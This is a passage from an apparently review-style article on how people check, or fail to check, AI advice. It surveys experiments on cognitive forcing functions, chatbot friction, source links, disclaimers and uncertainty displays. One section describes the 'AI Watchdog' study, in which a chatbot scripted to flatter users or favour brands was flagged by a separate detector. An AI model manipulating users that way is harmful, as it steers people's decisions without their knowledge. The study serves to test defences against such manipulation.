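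| Question | Right before | Right after | Confidence before (out of 7) | Confidence after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do antioxidants help female subfertility? | 64% | 36% | 1.4 | 5.0 |
| Does traction help low back pain? | 59% | 14% | 2.1 | 5.5 |
| Do sealants prevent tooth decay? | 77% | 100% | 3.8 | 6.0 |
| Does melatonin help with jet lag? | 55% | 95% | 2.8 | 5.4 |

The treatment works in the last two cases but not in the first two, according to the medical reviews the researchers used as their standard. Participants moved towards "yes" every time, perhaps because the web and the chatbot both tend to describe what a treatment is supposed to do. Their confidence rose on all four questions. On the two where they moved away from the correct answer, it started lower and rose by about 3.5 points, compared with 2.4 on the other two.

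Yazan and colleagues gave some participants a chatbot with a neutral tone and others a friendly one that used emojis and began its answers with "Amazing question!" The friendly tone didn't change how often people checked, but it made them agree more often with wrong answers. The researchers emphasise that this effect was statistically significant only for wrong answers. But its estimated size was nearly the same for right ones, so friendliness may make people agree more whether or not the answer is right.

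### Do low stakes explain the results?

One objection to all of these studies is that the participants had little reason to check. Nobody in the car experiment was buying a car, and the workers received $4 whatever they chose. On the cost-benefit account, skipping checks is sensible under these conditions, and the same person might check when a job or a patient's health was at risk.

Low pay can't be the whole explanation, because participants in the experiment by Yazan and colleagues checked much more than their pay would justify. At £12.50 an hour, a minute of a participant's time was worth about 21p. Suppose that the extra 10p was for a right answer (the paper describes it once as a reward for accuracy and once as payment for each question answered), that half of the chatbot's answers were wrong, and that a check would catch 80% of the errors. Then a check was worth

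0.50 × 0.80 × 10p = 4p

or about 12 seconds of paid time. Reading a web page usually takes longer than that. Someone interested only in the money would have skipped most checks, yet participants opened outside pages on 62% of the questions. Many of them must have had other motives. They may have been curious or wanted to do the task well, or they may have felt that the researchers expected it.

Laboratory studies can underestimate or overestimate how often people check. Participants may check less than people at work because they have no stake in the answer, or more because they have just installed a tracking extension and have a search button in view. Those who noticed how often the chatbot was wrong also had a much stronger reason to check than a typical chatbot user has. Liu and colleagues told participants that they might receive less money if they didn't take the tasks seriously, and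 planted errors still ended up in the finished work. But the threat was vague, and participants could not know that the researchers would count errors.

Experiments that varied the payment support part of the objection. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), participants asked for AI advice less often and gave more right answers when money was at stake. They were also more willing to say they didn't know, but having AI advice available still nearly eliminated such replies. In the maze experiment by Vasconcelos and colleagues, a larger bonus reduced the number of wrong suggestions people accepted, and the bonus and feedback in Shaw and Nave's third experiment had a similar effect.

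So higher stakes probably reduce overreliance. But none of these three experiments measured how often participants checked the AI's answer against an outside source. People with more money at stake may check more, think harder about the problem, or just ask the AI less. Asking less would raise accuracy without any checking if the AI's advice is bad, and could lower it if the advice is good.

Higher stakes outside the laboratory also tend to come with deadlines. Shaw and Nave tested time pressure in their second experiment, described in PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds*. All 485 participants could consult the chatbot, and half had only 30 seconds for each problem. The time limit generally reduced accuracy, but people still relied heavily on the chatbot. Its correct answers offset some of the accuracy lost to the time limit, while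 its wrong answers reduced accuracy with or without the limit. Since 30 seconds leaves little time to look anything up, this is evidence about reliance more than checking.

The larger gap is that none of the five experiments that recorded checking or searching observed professionals on tasks from their own work. The participants were students, online workers and volunteers. The 22 people who answered health questions for Mayerhofer and colleagues included one doctor, but the questions were not about a particular patient. Professionals might check more or less than these participants did. A physician reading an AI diagnosis has more to lose from an error and is better able to recognise one, but also has less time for each check and may have seen the system be right hundreds of times.

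## Experiments with cognitive forcing functions and added friction

In most experiments on checking, participants could accept the AI's answer immediately. Other experiments have used cognitive forcing functions, which make people think or act before they can see or accept the answer.

Cognitive forcing functions come from medicine. Doctors often make diagnostic errors because they are biased or combine information badly, even when they have the knowledge they need. One remedy is to teach them about these biases in courses and simulations. Cognitive forcing functions instead intervene while the doctor is deciding, for example with a checklist, a "diagnostic time-out" or a requirement to rule out another diagnosis. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) cites studies in which such interventions improved diagnosis more than teaching did. This fits Parasuraman and Manzey's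 conclusion that training does not prevent automation bias.

Buçinca and colleagues applied cognitive forcing functions to AI advice, and later experiments usually build on their work. They suspected that people rarely evaluate the explanation for each AI suggestion and instead form a general impression of how good the AI is. If so, better explanations would help little unless something also made people think about them.

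### Answer first, wait, or ask

Participants saw a photograph of a meal. They had to pick the ingredient with the most carbohydrate, then replace it with a low-carbohydrate one of similar flavour. Each step offered about ten options, so someone guessing would get the first step right about 10% of the time and both steps right about 1% of the time.

The simulated AI was right on 75% of the questions. When it was wrong, it had overlooked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and suggested replacing the one with the second most. On a plate of chicken, rice and broccoli, for instance, it might miss the rice and suggest replacing the broccoli. Participants could catch these errors by looking at the photograph, without consulting an outside source.

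The researchers analysed data from 199 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. Each person answered two blocks of questions, with a different design in each block.

| Design | What participants saw |
|---|---|
| No AI | The photograph and the two lists of ingredients |
| Explanation | The AI's suggestion at once, with estimates of the carbohydrate saved and the similarity in flavour |
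| Uncertainty | The same, plus the AI's confidence when it was unsure |
| Answer first | The suggestion and explanation only after they had given their own answer, which they could then change |
| Wait | A message that the AI was processing the image, then the suggestion and explanation after 30 seconds |
| Ask | A button that revealed the suggestion and explanation |

The last three are the cognitive forcing functions, and some earlier research supported each one. In earlier studies, people made better decisions when they saw an algorithm's advice after deciding for themselves, and they were more accurate when the algorithm was slower. Unsolicited advice can also provoke resistance, which is a reason to let people request advice instead.

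Answering first makes people do some of the thinking whether or not they expect it to be worth the effort. When participants have to wait 30 seconds, they give up less by thinking, because they have nothing else to do on the page. Having to ask for the suggestion is a weaker intervention, because people can press the button straight away. It could also reduce overreliance without making anyone check more carefully, because people who never see a wrong suggestion can't follow it.

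### What the forcing functions changed

Buçinca and colleagues combined the three forcing designs and compared them with the two designs that showed the suggestion at once.

| Outcome | No AI | AI shown at once | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI to the wrong ingredient | n/a | 64% | 48% |
| Found the right ingredient, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
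| Whole answer right, all questions | 17% | 35% | 33% |

When the AI was wrong, seeing its suggestion immediately cut the share of people who found the right ingredient from 49% to 8%. The forcing designs reversed slightly less than half of that drop. The share who chose a different wrong ingredient hardly changed (27% and 26%), so most of the people who stopped following the AI found the right one.

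The forcing designs had a weaker effect on how often participants copied the AI's entire wrong answer. Participants did so 30% of the time when they saw the answer immediately and 26% of the time with the forcing designs, a difference that could easily be chance. The forcing designs also didn't improve overall accuracy, and the three designs didn't differ significantly from one another.

If people got better on the questions where the AI was wrong but no better overall, they may have got slightly worse where it was right. The published averages allow a rough estimate. Let R be the share of participants who found the right ingredient when the AI was right. For the designs that showed the AI at once,

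0.75 × R + 0.25 × 0.08 = 0.56, so R = 0.72

and for the forcing designs,

0.75 × R + 0.25 × 0.27 = 0.57, so R = 0.67

When the AI was right, finding the right ingredient meant agreeing with it. By this measure, the forcing designs reduced agreement with right suggestions from about 72% to 67%, and with wrong ones from 64% to 48%. The gap widened from 8 to 19 percentage points, so participants became better at telling good suggestions from bad ones. For whole answers, the gap did not improve: it was about 16 points without forcing and 15 with it.

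The value of this trade depends on how often the AI is wrong. If e is the AI's error rate, the forcing designs gain 0.19 × e and lose 0.05 × (1 − e), which are equal when e is about 0.21. If the AI were wrong less than a fifth of the time, forcing would make people slightly less accurate at finding the ingredient. But the averages are rounded and the 5-point loss may be chance, so the true threshold could be much lower.

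### The cost in ratings and the role of need for cognition

On a five-point scale, participants rated the forcing designs as more complex on average than the designs that showed the AI's output immediately (2.95 against 2.64). They also trusted the AI a little less and were slightly less keen to use the system often (3.62 against 3.78), but neither difference was statistically significant. They preferred the forcing designs to having no AI, which they rated 3.13.

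Buçinca and colleagues describe a trade-off in which people gave the worst ratings to the designs that helped most. Their main evidence is that participants who trusted the AI more or liked the system more did worse when the AI was wrong. This correlation would be expected if people who trust the AI simply follow it more, so it doesn't establish that a forcing function has to be unpleasant to work.

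The researchers also asked four questions about need for cognition, which is how much a person enjoys effortful thinking, and split the participants at the median. When the AI was wrong, forcing functions raised the share who got the whole answer right from 2% to 11% among people with a high need for cognition. Among the others, the share rose from 3% to 6%, which was not significant. Buçinca and colleagues worry that forcing functions could widen the gap between people who enjoy thinking and people who don't.

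The two groups improved almost equally, though, at finding the right ingredient. People with a high need for cognition went from 8% to 29%, and the others from 9% to 26%. The researchers tested each group separately, and a significant gain in only one group doesn't establish that the gains differ. People with a high need for cognition were also the ones who trusted and liked the forcing designs less.

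### Leaving out part of the explanation

Another way to make people think is to give them an incomplete explanation. In *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making*, de Jong, Paananen and colleagues (2025) gave participants an AI suggestion with a full explanation, a partial one or none. In one experiment, 264 people looked for the shortest path through a network in which each connection had a length. In the other, 210 people corrected spelling and grammar in short texts.

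Partial explanations reduced overreliance on wrong suggestions, although the results varied with participants' need for cognition and task difficulty. However, *AI Watchdog* (2026), a later experiment on manipulative chatbots, cites this work as evidence that partial explanations reduce overreliance less than full ones. If that is right, explanations that make a suggestion easy to check may reduce overreliance more than explanations that make people fill in the gaps. The maze experiment by Vasconcelos and colleagues is consistent with this, since people accepted fewer wrong exits when they could see the whole route.

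### Questioning the AI's plan

Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) studied longer pieces of work rather than single suggestions. Some AI tools now show users a plan of steps to review before writing anything. The researchers gave 214 people from Prolific five writing tasks, such as analysing reviews of a productivity app. Each task came with an AI plan and a draft based on it. Three of the five plans had a planted error: one had a wrong step, one lacked a necessary step, and one included irrelevant steps.

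Participants rated how ready the output was, answered a prompt about the plan, rated the output again and wrote feedback on it. The researchers varied the prompt:

- The assumptions prompt asked what the AI must have assumed when it chose a particular step. Participants could pick from a list or write their own answer.
- The what-if prompt asked participants to choose the most critical step and say what would happen if it failed or changed.
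- A third group answered both prompts.
- A control group only clicked a button to proceed.

Overreliance was lowest with the assumptions prompt and highest with the what-if prompt. That difference was significant, but the difference between the assumptions prompt and the control group was not. The experiment therefore supports the claim that some prompts are worse than others more strongly than the claim that any prompt is better than a plain button.

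The researchers' follow-up analysis, which adjusted for differences between tasks and people, makes this harder to interpret. In the raw data, accuracy was highest with the assumptions prompt and lowest with the what-if prompt. The adjusted model reverses this order, and the odds of accurate feedback are less than half as high with the assumptions prompt as with no prompt. The tasks with planted errors, which were harder in the raw data, also become the easier ones. Both reversals would occur if the model had used inaccurate feedback as the outcome. The model would then support the assumptions prompt, but the paper presents the figures as odds of being accurate.

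Dropouts could also have affected the comparison. The researchers assigned participants to groups in rotation, but 60 people finished in the control group and only 45 in the group with the assumptions prompt. If the groups began at the same size, at least a quarter of the assumptions group dropped out, and those who stayed may have been more patient. Friction alone doesn't explain the lower number, because 59 people finished in the group that had to answer both prompts.

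Participants rated the combination of both prompts as the most helpful, although it didn't significantly reduce overreliance. According to the paper's abstract, users found the what-if prompt more helpful than the assumptions prompt, but the detailed results show no significant difference between the two. In separate interviews with 12 people who tried each prompt, 6 preferred the assumptions prompt and 4 preferred the what-if prompt.

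### When more effort adds nothing

*AI Watchdog* tested whether a warning works better when users also have to respond to it. Participants planned a trip and a work presentation with a chatbot scripted to use manipulative tactics, such as flattery or favouring a brand. When a separate program detected manipulation in the conversation, it showed one group a warning. Another group also had to reply to the warning in writing.

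Without a warning, participants followed 71.7% of the chatbot's manipulative recommendations. With the warning alone, they followed 53.7%. When participants got the warning and also had to write a reply, compliance was not detectably lower than with no warning. Writing may have taken up attention that people needed to examine the chatbot's message, but the researchers didn't measure attention.

The experiment had only 30 people in each of its five groups, so it could easily have missed a small benefit from the written reply. It measured compliance only with manipulative recommendations, so it can't show whether the warning also made people reject good advice.

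*AI Watchdog* cites another failure in a setting with much higher stakes, an experiment by Vejandla and colleagues in which cognitive forcing did not counteract biased AI advice about mental health emergencies.

### Thinking, checking and telling right from wrong

A forcing function can make people think harder without making them check anything, and people who do both can still follow bad advice. Most of the experiments measured only one or two of these outcomes.

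| Design | Thinking | Checking against a source | Telling right advice from wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer first, wait or ask (Buçinca and colleagues) | No direct measure | No source to check | Better at the first step, no better on whole answers |
| Assumptions prompt (Ghosh and colleagues) | More people revised their first rating than with no prompt | Interviewees often went back to the source documents | Less overreliance than with the what-if prompt, but no clear gain over no prompt |
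| Six chatbot frictions (Chen and Gero) | More effort, and better recall with most designs | No facts to check | No planted errors |
| Evidence before the answer (Lee and colleagues) | No direct measure | At least one person inspected the evidence first | No comparison group |

*Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots* (2026) has the clearest results on effort. Chen and Gero asked 24 people to write short paragraphs on topics such as nuclear power, using an ordinary chatbot, no chatbot, and six chatbots with added friction. One required prompts of at least 20 words and gave replies about half as long as the prompt. One made users draft a response before it replied. One showed its answer only while the user held down four keys, and another showed its answer for only 15 seconds at a time. One gave a single sentence per turn, and the last replied only with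 questions.

All six made the task slower and more demanding than the ordinary chatbot did, and on average people took longer with any of them than when they wrote alone. They also felt more ownership of the text. The chatbot that only asked questions improved memory most. On a scale from 0 to 1, people's recall of what they had written averaged 0.38 with the ordinary chatbot and was 0.40 higher with the one that only asked questions.

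Drafting a response first, the closest of the six to the answer-first design of Buçinca and colleagues, was the exception to the general improvement in recall. It may need more time than participants had. Chen and Gero cite a study by Zhi and colleagues in which people who started a task alone before getting AI help showed stronger critical thinking when they had enough time.

There is less evidence that friction makes people consult sources. In interviews by Ghosh and colleagues, participants answering either prompt often returned to the documents they had been given, including some who had barely looked at them before. One person, unsure how to start checking a draft, went back to a step in the plan and realised the AI had assumed access to information that the documents didn't contain. The 12 participants were thinking aloud with a researcher present, so they may have been more thorough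 than usual.

In *VArify*, Lee, Lam and colleagues (2026) tested a more direct approach with six people who had food-science experience. Their system answers questions using facts from more than 155,000 scientific papers, and it shows the evidence it retrieved before the user reveals the answer. One participant inspected the evidence first, as intended. Others found the order confusing or didn't notice the control that revealed the answer.

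Showing evidence first also can't help much when the evidence is missing. One question put to an earlier version of the system was why spinach is good for gout. The system recognised gout as a disease but didn't recognise spinach as a food to look up, and the only sign of this was a missing row in a table. Lee and colleagues conclude that users can't verify information that is absent from both the retrieved evidence and their own knowledge.

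### Objections to friction

How much people dislike added friction depends on what it makes them do. Chen and Gero's participants were most frustrated by the 20-word minimum and the 15-second time limit. One objected to having to "supply 100 words to get back 50 words". They were least frustrated by drafting a response first, and several valued being asked for their own view. Ghosh and colleagues found no significant difference in overall mental workload between people who answered prompts about the plan and people who just clicked a button. So a design can ask for some thought without making the whole task feel much harder. But these average ratings come from people who had agreed to finish a short session, while an employee who finds a tool annoying can switch to another one.

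**People learn to get around added friction.** Some of Chen and Gero's participants did so within an hour. The 20-word chatbot had a filter against padding, but one person added long strings of repeated letters to ordinary requests, and another pasted in the model's earlier replies. Others complied but defeated the purpose in less obvious ways. When an answer was hard to keep on the screen, they asked for a shorter one, which left them less to read and check.

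The plan experiment is more encouraging, because participants examined several steps on average when the assumptions prompt required only one. But they could earn a bonus for good feedback, which gave them a reason to be thorough, and they saw the prompt on only five tasks.

Sessions lasted about 15 minutes in Buçinca's experiment and about an hour in Ghosh's and in Chen and Gero's, so these experiments don't show what people do after months of use. *Who Does What?*, an analysis of the roles people give language models in decisions, cites earlier findings that forcing functions can worsen automation bias, including through "alert fatigue" among physicians.

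**People may reject good advice.** The estimate from Buçinca's averages suggests a small loss of this kind, about 5 percentage points. Ghosh and colleagues measured this loss directly by counting how often participants rejected error-free outputs. The rate was highest in the control group and lowest with the assumptions prompt, but the differences were not significant. Their prompts asked about the reasoning behind the plan and didn't suggest it was wrong, which may be why the prompts didn't make people more suspicious of good work.

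This objection becomes more serious as AI systems improve. If 1 answer in 100 is wrong, a design that makes people doubt 2% of right answers creates nearly two unwarranted doubts for every error, even if it catches every error. These doubts do little harm if people then check a source and find that the answer was right. They do more harm when people have nothing to check and rely on their own guess.

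### Where to place friction

A designer who accepts these results would probably avoid adding friction to every answer. Suppose that an AI system gives 1,000 answers, 50 of them wrong, and that a 30-second wait has the average effect that Buçinca and colleagues found at the first step of their task. Waiting before every answer would take 500 minutes and help people correct about 10 more errors. It might also lead them to replace about 48 right answers with wrong ones.

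Suppose the system can identify 100 answers that contain 30 of the 50 errors. Making users wait only on those would take 50 minutes and correct about 6 more errors, or one for every 9 minutes, but might lose about 4 right answers. Buçinca and colleagues suggest using the strongest forcing functions only in the small fraction of cases where they are likely to improve the decision. This requires a system that can predict its own errors reasonably well, and the other 20 errors would remain in answers that users have even less reason to doubt.

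The best kind of friction also depends on what the user knows. Answering first makes sense when people can form a useful opinion, as a radiologist can about a scan. It helps less when someone asks about an obscure fact, because their first answer would be a guess. In that case the required step should lead the user to a source, for instance by showing the relevant passage and asking whether it supports the claim. The assumptions prompt worked in a similar way for some of Ghosh's interviewees, because it directed them to a specific step they could compare with the documents.

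Given the result in *AI Watchdog*, designers should also test a light version before they add a written response or a delay. The test needs to include both right and wrong AI answers and record which sources people open.

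## Experiments with sources, warnings and uncertainty displays

Links, warnings and confidence ratings give people information about an AI answer without making them wait or respond. In the cost-benefit model, a link makes checking easier. A general warning may raise the reader's estimate of how often the AI is wrong, but it applies equally to every answer. A confidence rating can mark one answer as more doubtful than another, so it could lead people to check the answers most likely to be wrong.

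### Sources and explanations

*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* reports an online experiment in which each of 308 participants saw eight AI answers, four right and four wrong. Some answers came with a one-paragraph explanation, some with three links, some with both and some with neither. Participants could open the links, but the researchers asked them not to search the web themselves.

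| What came with the answer | Agreed with the AI when it was right | Agreed with the AI when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Links | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Explanation and links | 79.9% | 76.9% |

Explanations made people agree more with the AI whether it was right or wrong. Links reduced agreement with wrong answers and seemed to raise agreement with right ones, though that increase may be due to chance.

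Chatbots that provide links usually explain their answers too, so the last row is the closest to ordinary use. People who got both links and an explanation accepted 76.9% of wrong answers, hardly fewer than people who got the answer alone. Leaving out the explanation would raise users' accuracy by 8.7 percentage points when the AI is wrong and lower it by 6.5 points when the AI is right. If e is the AI's error rate, links alone would produce more right answers overall only if 8.7 × e exceeded 6.5 × (1 − e), which means the AI would have to be wrong more than about 43% of the time. Kim and colleagues also warn that links alone can lower overall accuracy when the AI is much more accurate than its users.

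People also agreed with wrong answers less often when the explanation contradicted itself (69.7% of the time, compared with 83.3% when the explanation was consistent). Three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers happened to contain a contradiction. One said that skin contains a higher percentage of water than lungs, then put skin at 64% and lungs at 83%. The researchers didn't assign the contradictions at random, so those three questions may have differed in other ways. People didn't click on links significantly more often when the explanation contradicted itself.

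Links may have reduced overreliance partly without anyone opening them. When the AI was wrong, participants' final answers were correct 19.5% of the time without links, 24.2% with links they didn't click, and 37.0% with links they clicked. Participants clicked links for about a quarter of the wrong answers that had them. Those cases accounted for a little over half of the total improvement, and cases without a click accounted for the rest. This split is rough, because people who click may be more careful anyway. Of the 308 participants, 189 never clicked and 45 clicked every time they could.

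### Confidence in answers with unopened links

Links also raised people's average confidence, measured on a seven-point scale. It rose from 4.55 to 5.50 after a right answer without an explanation, and from 4.92 to 5.43 after a wrong answer.

Kim and colleagues don't report confidence separately for people who clicked and people who didn't, but clicks can't easily account for the whole increase. People clicked on only 28.2% of the right answers that had links and no explanation. If confidence had stayed at 4.55 when they didn't click, it would have needed to average 7.9 when they did, which is off the scale. This assumes that clickers and non-clickers started out equally confident, but only a large difference between them would change the conclusion. Links therefore very probably raised confidence among people who never opened them. One participant wrote, "If Theta supplied sources for its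 answers, I felt the answers were more credible." (Theta was the name of the fictional AI.)

Kim and colleagues caution that broken or irrelevant links could make an answer look more trustworthy without helping anyone correct it. The layout of the evidence may also matter. Warren and colleagues cite their earlier work, in which people engaged more with sources when evidence was built into the page, for example in a drop-down panel. Some of the people they interviewed wanted to see the relevant excerpt instead of just a link.

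Showing people how to ask for sources produced more sources but few corrections. In the companion study by Kim and colleagues, 16 people each answered three questions with ChatGPT, then tried the same questions again after seeing example prompts, such as a request for supporting sources. ChatGPT gave sources in 17 of 48 cases the first time and 30 the second time. Participants changed their answer in only 3 of the 47 cases they repeated, each time from wrong to right, and in 2 of those ChatGPT's answer had also changed to the right one. But most of the original answers were already right, so there were few to correct.

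### General warnings

Blanchard and colleagues review two experiments in which general warnings had little effect. In a randomised trial by Kıyak and colleagues, medical students used ChatGPT to help with diagnoses. Showing some of them the standard notice that "ChatGPT can make mistakes" did not change how readily they took its advice. Spearing and colleagues warned people that AI is an unreliable source before showing them AI-generated misinformation. The warning reduced general trust in AI but did not significantly reduce the influence of the specific false claims.

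Two reasons are possible under the cost-benefit model. Medical students probably already know that ChatGPT makes mistakes, so the notice may not change their estimate of the error rate. Even if it does, the notice doesn't help them choose which answers to check.

Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, got a better result from a disclaimer. They recruited 400 people from Prolific to answer two logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, and to estimate the number of chickpeas or jellybeans in two jars. Participants answered each question alone, saw advice from the language model GPT-4o, and then answered again. The researchers varied the advice:

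- One group saw the ordinary advice.
- Another saw the same advice followed by a disclaimer that began "Remember to verify this information and adapt it to your specific problem".
- A third saw the advice with words highlighted in red or pink where the model had given them a low probability.
- A fourth saw advice that supported an answer without stating it, so they had to work it out.

The table covers the logic questions, where the advice was right half the time. It leaves out cases where the participant's first answer already matched the advice.

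| Design | Switched to right advice | Switched to wrong advice | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary advice | 66% | 56% | 1.17 |
| Disclaimer | 71% | 44% | 1.62 |
| Highlighting | 52% | 38% | 1.35 |
| Unstated answer | 58% | 37% | 1.54 |

The disclaimer was the only design that significantly improved the ratio (p = 0.04), and it did not do so on the jars. The researchers compared three designs on several measures and two tasks, so this one result could be chance.

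It is also unclear how the disclaimer affected people. Bo and colleagues used it to tell participants to verify the advice, but they had deliberately chosen tasks that were hard to look up. They reworded one logic question so a search engine wouldn't find the answer, and they photographed the jars themselves. The disclaimer probably made people reason more carefully, or trust the advice less, without leading them to check other sources. The median participant finished in under ten minutes, and the researchers acknowledge that people may learn to ignore a disclaimer they see every day.

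### Why less overreliance may not mean better answers

Highlighting reduced the share of people who switched to wrong advice by 18 percentage points. The share who switched to right advice also fell, by 14 points, though that drop may be due to chance.

These changes are less favourable than they look. Someone whose first answer differed from right advice must have been wrong, so rejecting the advice always leaves a wrong answer. Rejecting wrong advice leaves a right answer only if the person was right to begin with, and only 36% of first answers were. Suppose that 100 people get right advice, 100 get wrong advice, and everyone's first answer differs from the advice they get. Highlighting would lose 14 right answers in the first group. In the second, it would save 9 even if half of the first answers were right:

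18 × 0.50 = 9

In this example, overreliance falls, but people get fewer answers right. In the experiment itself, final accuracy did not differ significantly between the designs. As with forcing functions, the net effect on accuracy would be worse with a more reliable AI.

In the experiment with jars, when participants had to do the last step of the calculation themselves, the share who moved their answers at all towards helpful advice fell from 91% to 67%, and the share who moved them towards unhelpful advice fell from 85% to 57%. They relied on the AI less, but were not significantly better at choosing when to rely on it.

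Participants' confidence was a poor guide to whether they had chosen correctly. On the logic questions, they gained more confidence when they wrongly followed or rejected the advice than when they made the right choice. A user who checks only when they feel unsure would therefore tend to leave some of their worst decisions unchecked.

### Uncertainty in words

A chatbot can also say how sure it is. Blanchard and colleagues describe an experiment by Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) in which people looked up medical information with an AI search engine that sometimes expressed doubt. According to *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026), people relied less on wrong answers when the system said "I'm not sure, but...". The impersonal "there is an uncertainty, but..." was less effective.

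In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) measured how often people relied on an answer depending on the phrase that introduced it. Blanchard and colleagues describe the alternative to relying on the answer as looking it up independently, so the study comes close to measuring the decision to check.

| Phrase before the answer | Share who relied on it |
|---|---|
| "I'm not sure, maybe it's" | 4% |
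| "I'm pretty sure it's" | 52% |
| "I'm fairly sure it's" | 68% |
| "I'm sure it's" | 88% |
| "I am certain it's" | 96% |

The listed shares are all multiples of 4%, which suggests about 25 responses per phrase. With so few responses, the gap between "pretty sure" and "fairly sure" may be noise, but the gap between 4% and 96% is too large to be noise.

People respond to these phrases, but they benefit only if the wording is more doubtful when the answer is more likely to be wrong. The phrase "I am certain" before a wrong answer will discourage people from checking when they most need to. Blanchard and colleagues cite work by Steyvers and colleagues in which matching the wording of explanations to the model's internal confidence narrowed the gap between how accurate people thought the model was and how accurate it was.

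### A percentage, a diagram or shaded words

Villavicencio and colleagues tested whether it matters which part of an answer the uncertainty refers to. They asked 192 people without medical jobs eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions, four of which the AI answered wrongly. Participants could open the supplied links or use a Google panel on the same page, and the software recorded both.

All participants saw the same AI answers, but with different displays:

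- A bar showed one uncertainty percentage for the whole answer.
- A diagram split the answer into a main claim and the arguments for and against it, each with its own percentage.
- Red shading marked individual words, with darker red for greater uncertainty.
- A control group saw no uncertainty information.

Shading words raised people's agreement with the AI from 67.4% to 73.0%. Agreement rose by almost the same amount for wrong answers (51.7% to 57.3%) as for right ones (82.7% to 88.6%), so the shading didn't help people distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Perhaps people found an answer with only a few red words reassuring. The single percentage made people slightly less confident in their own answers but did not significantly change agreement or checking.

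People who saw the diagram clicked on links and searched the web less than the control group, although they were no more likely to agree with the AI. They were also less confident in their own answers. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that people may have treated the diagram as a form of verification. One participant saw no need to check because the AI had summarised "all key information". However, the displays differed in layout and in how the researchers calculated the uncertainty, so a diagram without percentages might have had the same effect.

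None of the displays significantly changed accuracy, which was between 62% and 66% in every group.

### An example of selective checking

People who saw the diagram checked the AI's wrong answers more often than its right ones. They clicked links for 20.4% of wrong answers and 11.8% of right ones, and searched the web for 33.9% of wrong answers and 15.7% of right ones. Earlier experiments by Kim's and Yazan's teams had found almost no such difference.

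Half of the answers were wrong, so if participants had spread the same number of clicks evenly, they would have checked about 16% of both right and wrong answers. By choosing which answers to check, they checked about a quarter more wrong answers than that, but they still didn't click on a link for roughly 80% of wrong answers. Checking a random half of all answers would have covered many more of the errors.

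The diagram group is harder to compare with the control group because the paper's figures are inconsistent. The paper reports an overall link-click rate of 31.8% for the diagram group, about twice what 11.8% and 20.4% imply. Some of its percentages may count clicks rather than answers with a click, since one reported range goes above 100%. If so, the diagram group made about 20 clicks per 100 right answers and 37 per 100 wrong ones, while the control group made about 39 and 85. However, Villavicencio and colleagues found no significant difference between right and wrong answers in the control group.

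The diagram therefore may not have caused the selective checking. Participants could have reacted to implausible claims or broken links, which some of them mentioned. The click counts may also overstate selective checking, because someone who finds a page that contradicts the AI may open another. Wrong answers would then get more clicks even if people were no more likely to start checking them.

### Telling people where a system fails

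A warning can be more useful if it specifies which outputs tend to be wrong. Blanchard and colleagues report that Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023) gave people descriptions of where an AI system tended to fail. Across three kinds of task, the descriptions helped people detect errors and decide when to rely on the AI.

The earlier example of 1,000 answers with 100 errors shows why this could work better than a general warning. There, 200 checks made at random caught 14 errors, with a 70% chance of success for each check on a wrong answer. Now suppose that 60 of the errors are among 200 answers that contain a legal citation. Someone who checks only those 200 will catch

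60 × 0.70 = 42 errors

This person finds three times as many errors with the same number of checks, but may also feel safer about the other 800 answers, which contain 40 errors.

The approach depends on accurate knowledge of where the system fails. Descriptions of those failures could go out of date when a company updates its model, and a company that advertises a tool as reliable has little reason to publicise its weak points. Even experts may struggle to recognise which tasks an AI system does badly, according to Blanchard and colleagues, who cite a field experiment with management consultants.

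There is also no direct evidence that people check some kinds of content more because they know those kinds are error-prone. In the studies Blanchard and colleagues reviewed, researchers interested in this used one type of content throughout, such as medical questions. A fair test would compare content people believe is risky with content they believe is safe.

### Factuality indicators

Warren and colleagues ran the largest of these experiments, with 5,151 American adults who used AI at least monthly. They tested factuality indicators, features meant to help users judge whether an answer is true. Each participant looked at a screenshot of one chatbot conversation for at least 30 seconds. The conversation was about caring for a snake plant, a physics calculation or the dose of a blood pressure drug, and the chatbot's answer was either right or wrong. The wrong drug answer gave a starting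 dose five times too high.

Each screenshot had one of six designs. One had no indicator, and another showed source icons. Three gave a high or low confidence rating, as a text label, a speech bubble or a percentage (85% or 30%). The last combined source icons with a sentence such as "Plant experts agree".

Participants rated the answer, learned whether it was right, and then gave their impression of the chatbot again. The indicators made only small differences to the first ratings:

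- **Perceived accuracy:** Wrong answers scored 3.63 out of 5 and right ones 3.78. Among people who saw a confidence rating, answers marked as low confidence scored 3.62 and those marked as high confidence 3.77. A low rating therefore lowered perceived accuracy about as much as a real error did, which was very little.
- **Trust:** Text labels and source icons produced slightly more trust than percentages did. The indicators often did no better than having no indicator at all.
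- **Topic:** People rated the medical answers as less accurate than the others, and confidence ratings seemed to have less effect on them.

Once participants learned whether the answer was right, the type of indicator no longer made a detectable difference. Among people who had seen a confidence rating, trust rose by 0.45 points if the answer was right and fell by 1.42 if it was wrong. Trust fell further when a wrong answer had come with a high confidence rating.

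These results may understate the effect indicators can have, because participants could not click on anything or look anything up, and they had no decision to make. Someone about to take the drug might pay far more attention to a 30% confidence rating. The experiment measured only impressions, so it gives no evidence about whether the indicators lead to more checking or less overreliance.

Warren and colleagues also interviewed eight people aged 16 to 29, who wanted confidence ratings but disagreed about what the ratings meant. Some took a percentage as the chance that the answer was right. Others took it as the share of the answer that was accurate, or the share that came from the cited source. One person assumed that high confidence meant the AI had already double-checked, and said, "So I wouldn't need to do that". Someone who reads 85% as the chance that a legal citation is right has good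 reason to look it up, since that leaves a 15% chance of error, but someone who thinks the AI has already checked it has no reason to.

### The interventions compared

In the table, "no clear change" means the researchers found no statistically significant difference. A dash means Blanchard and colleagues, who describe the study, give no separate result.

| Intervention | Checking | Overreliance | Underreliance |
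|---|---|---|---|
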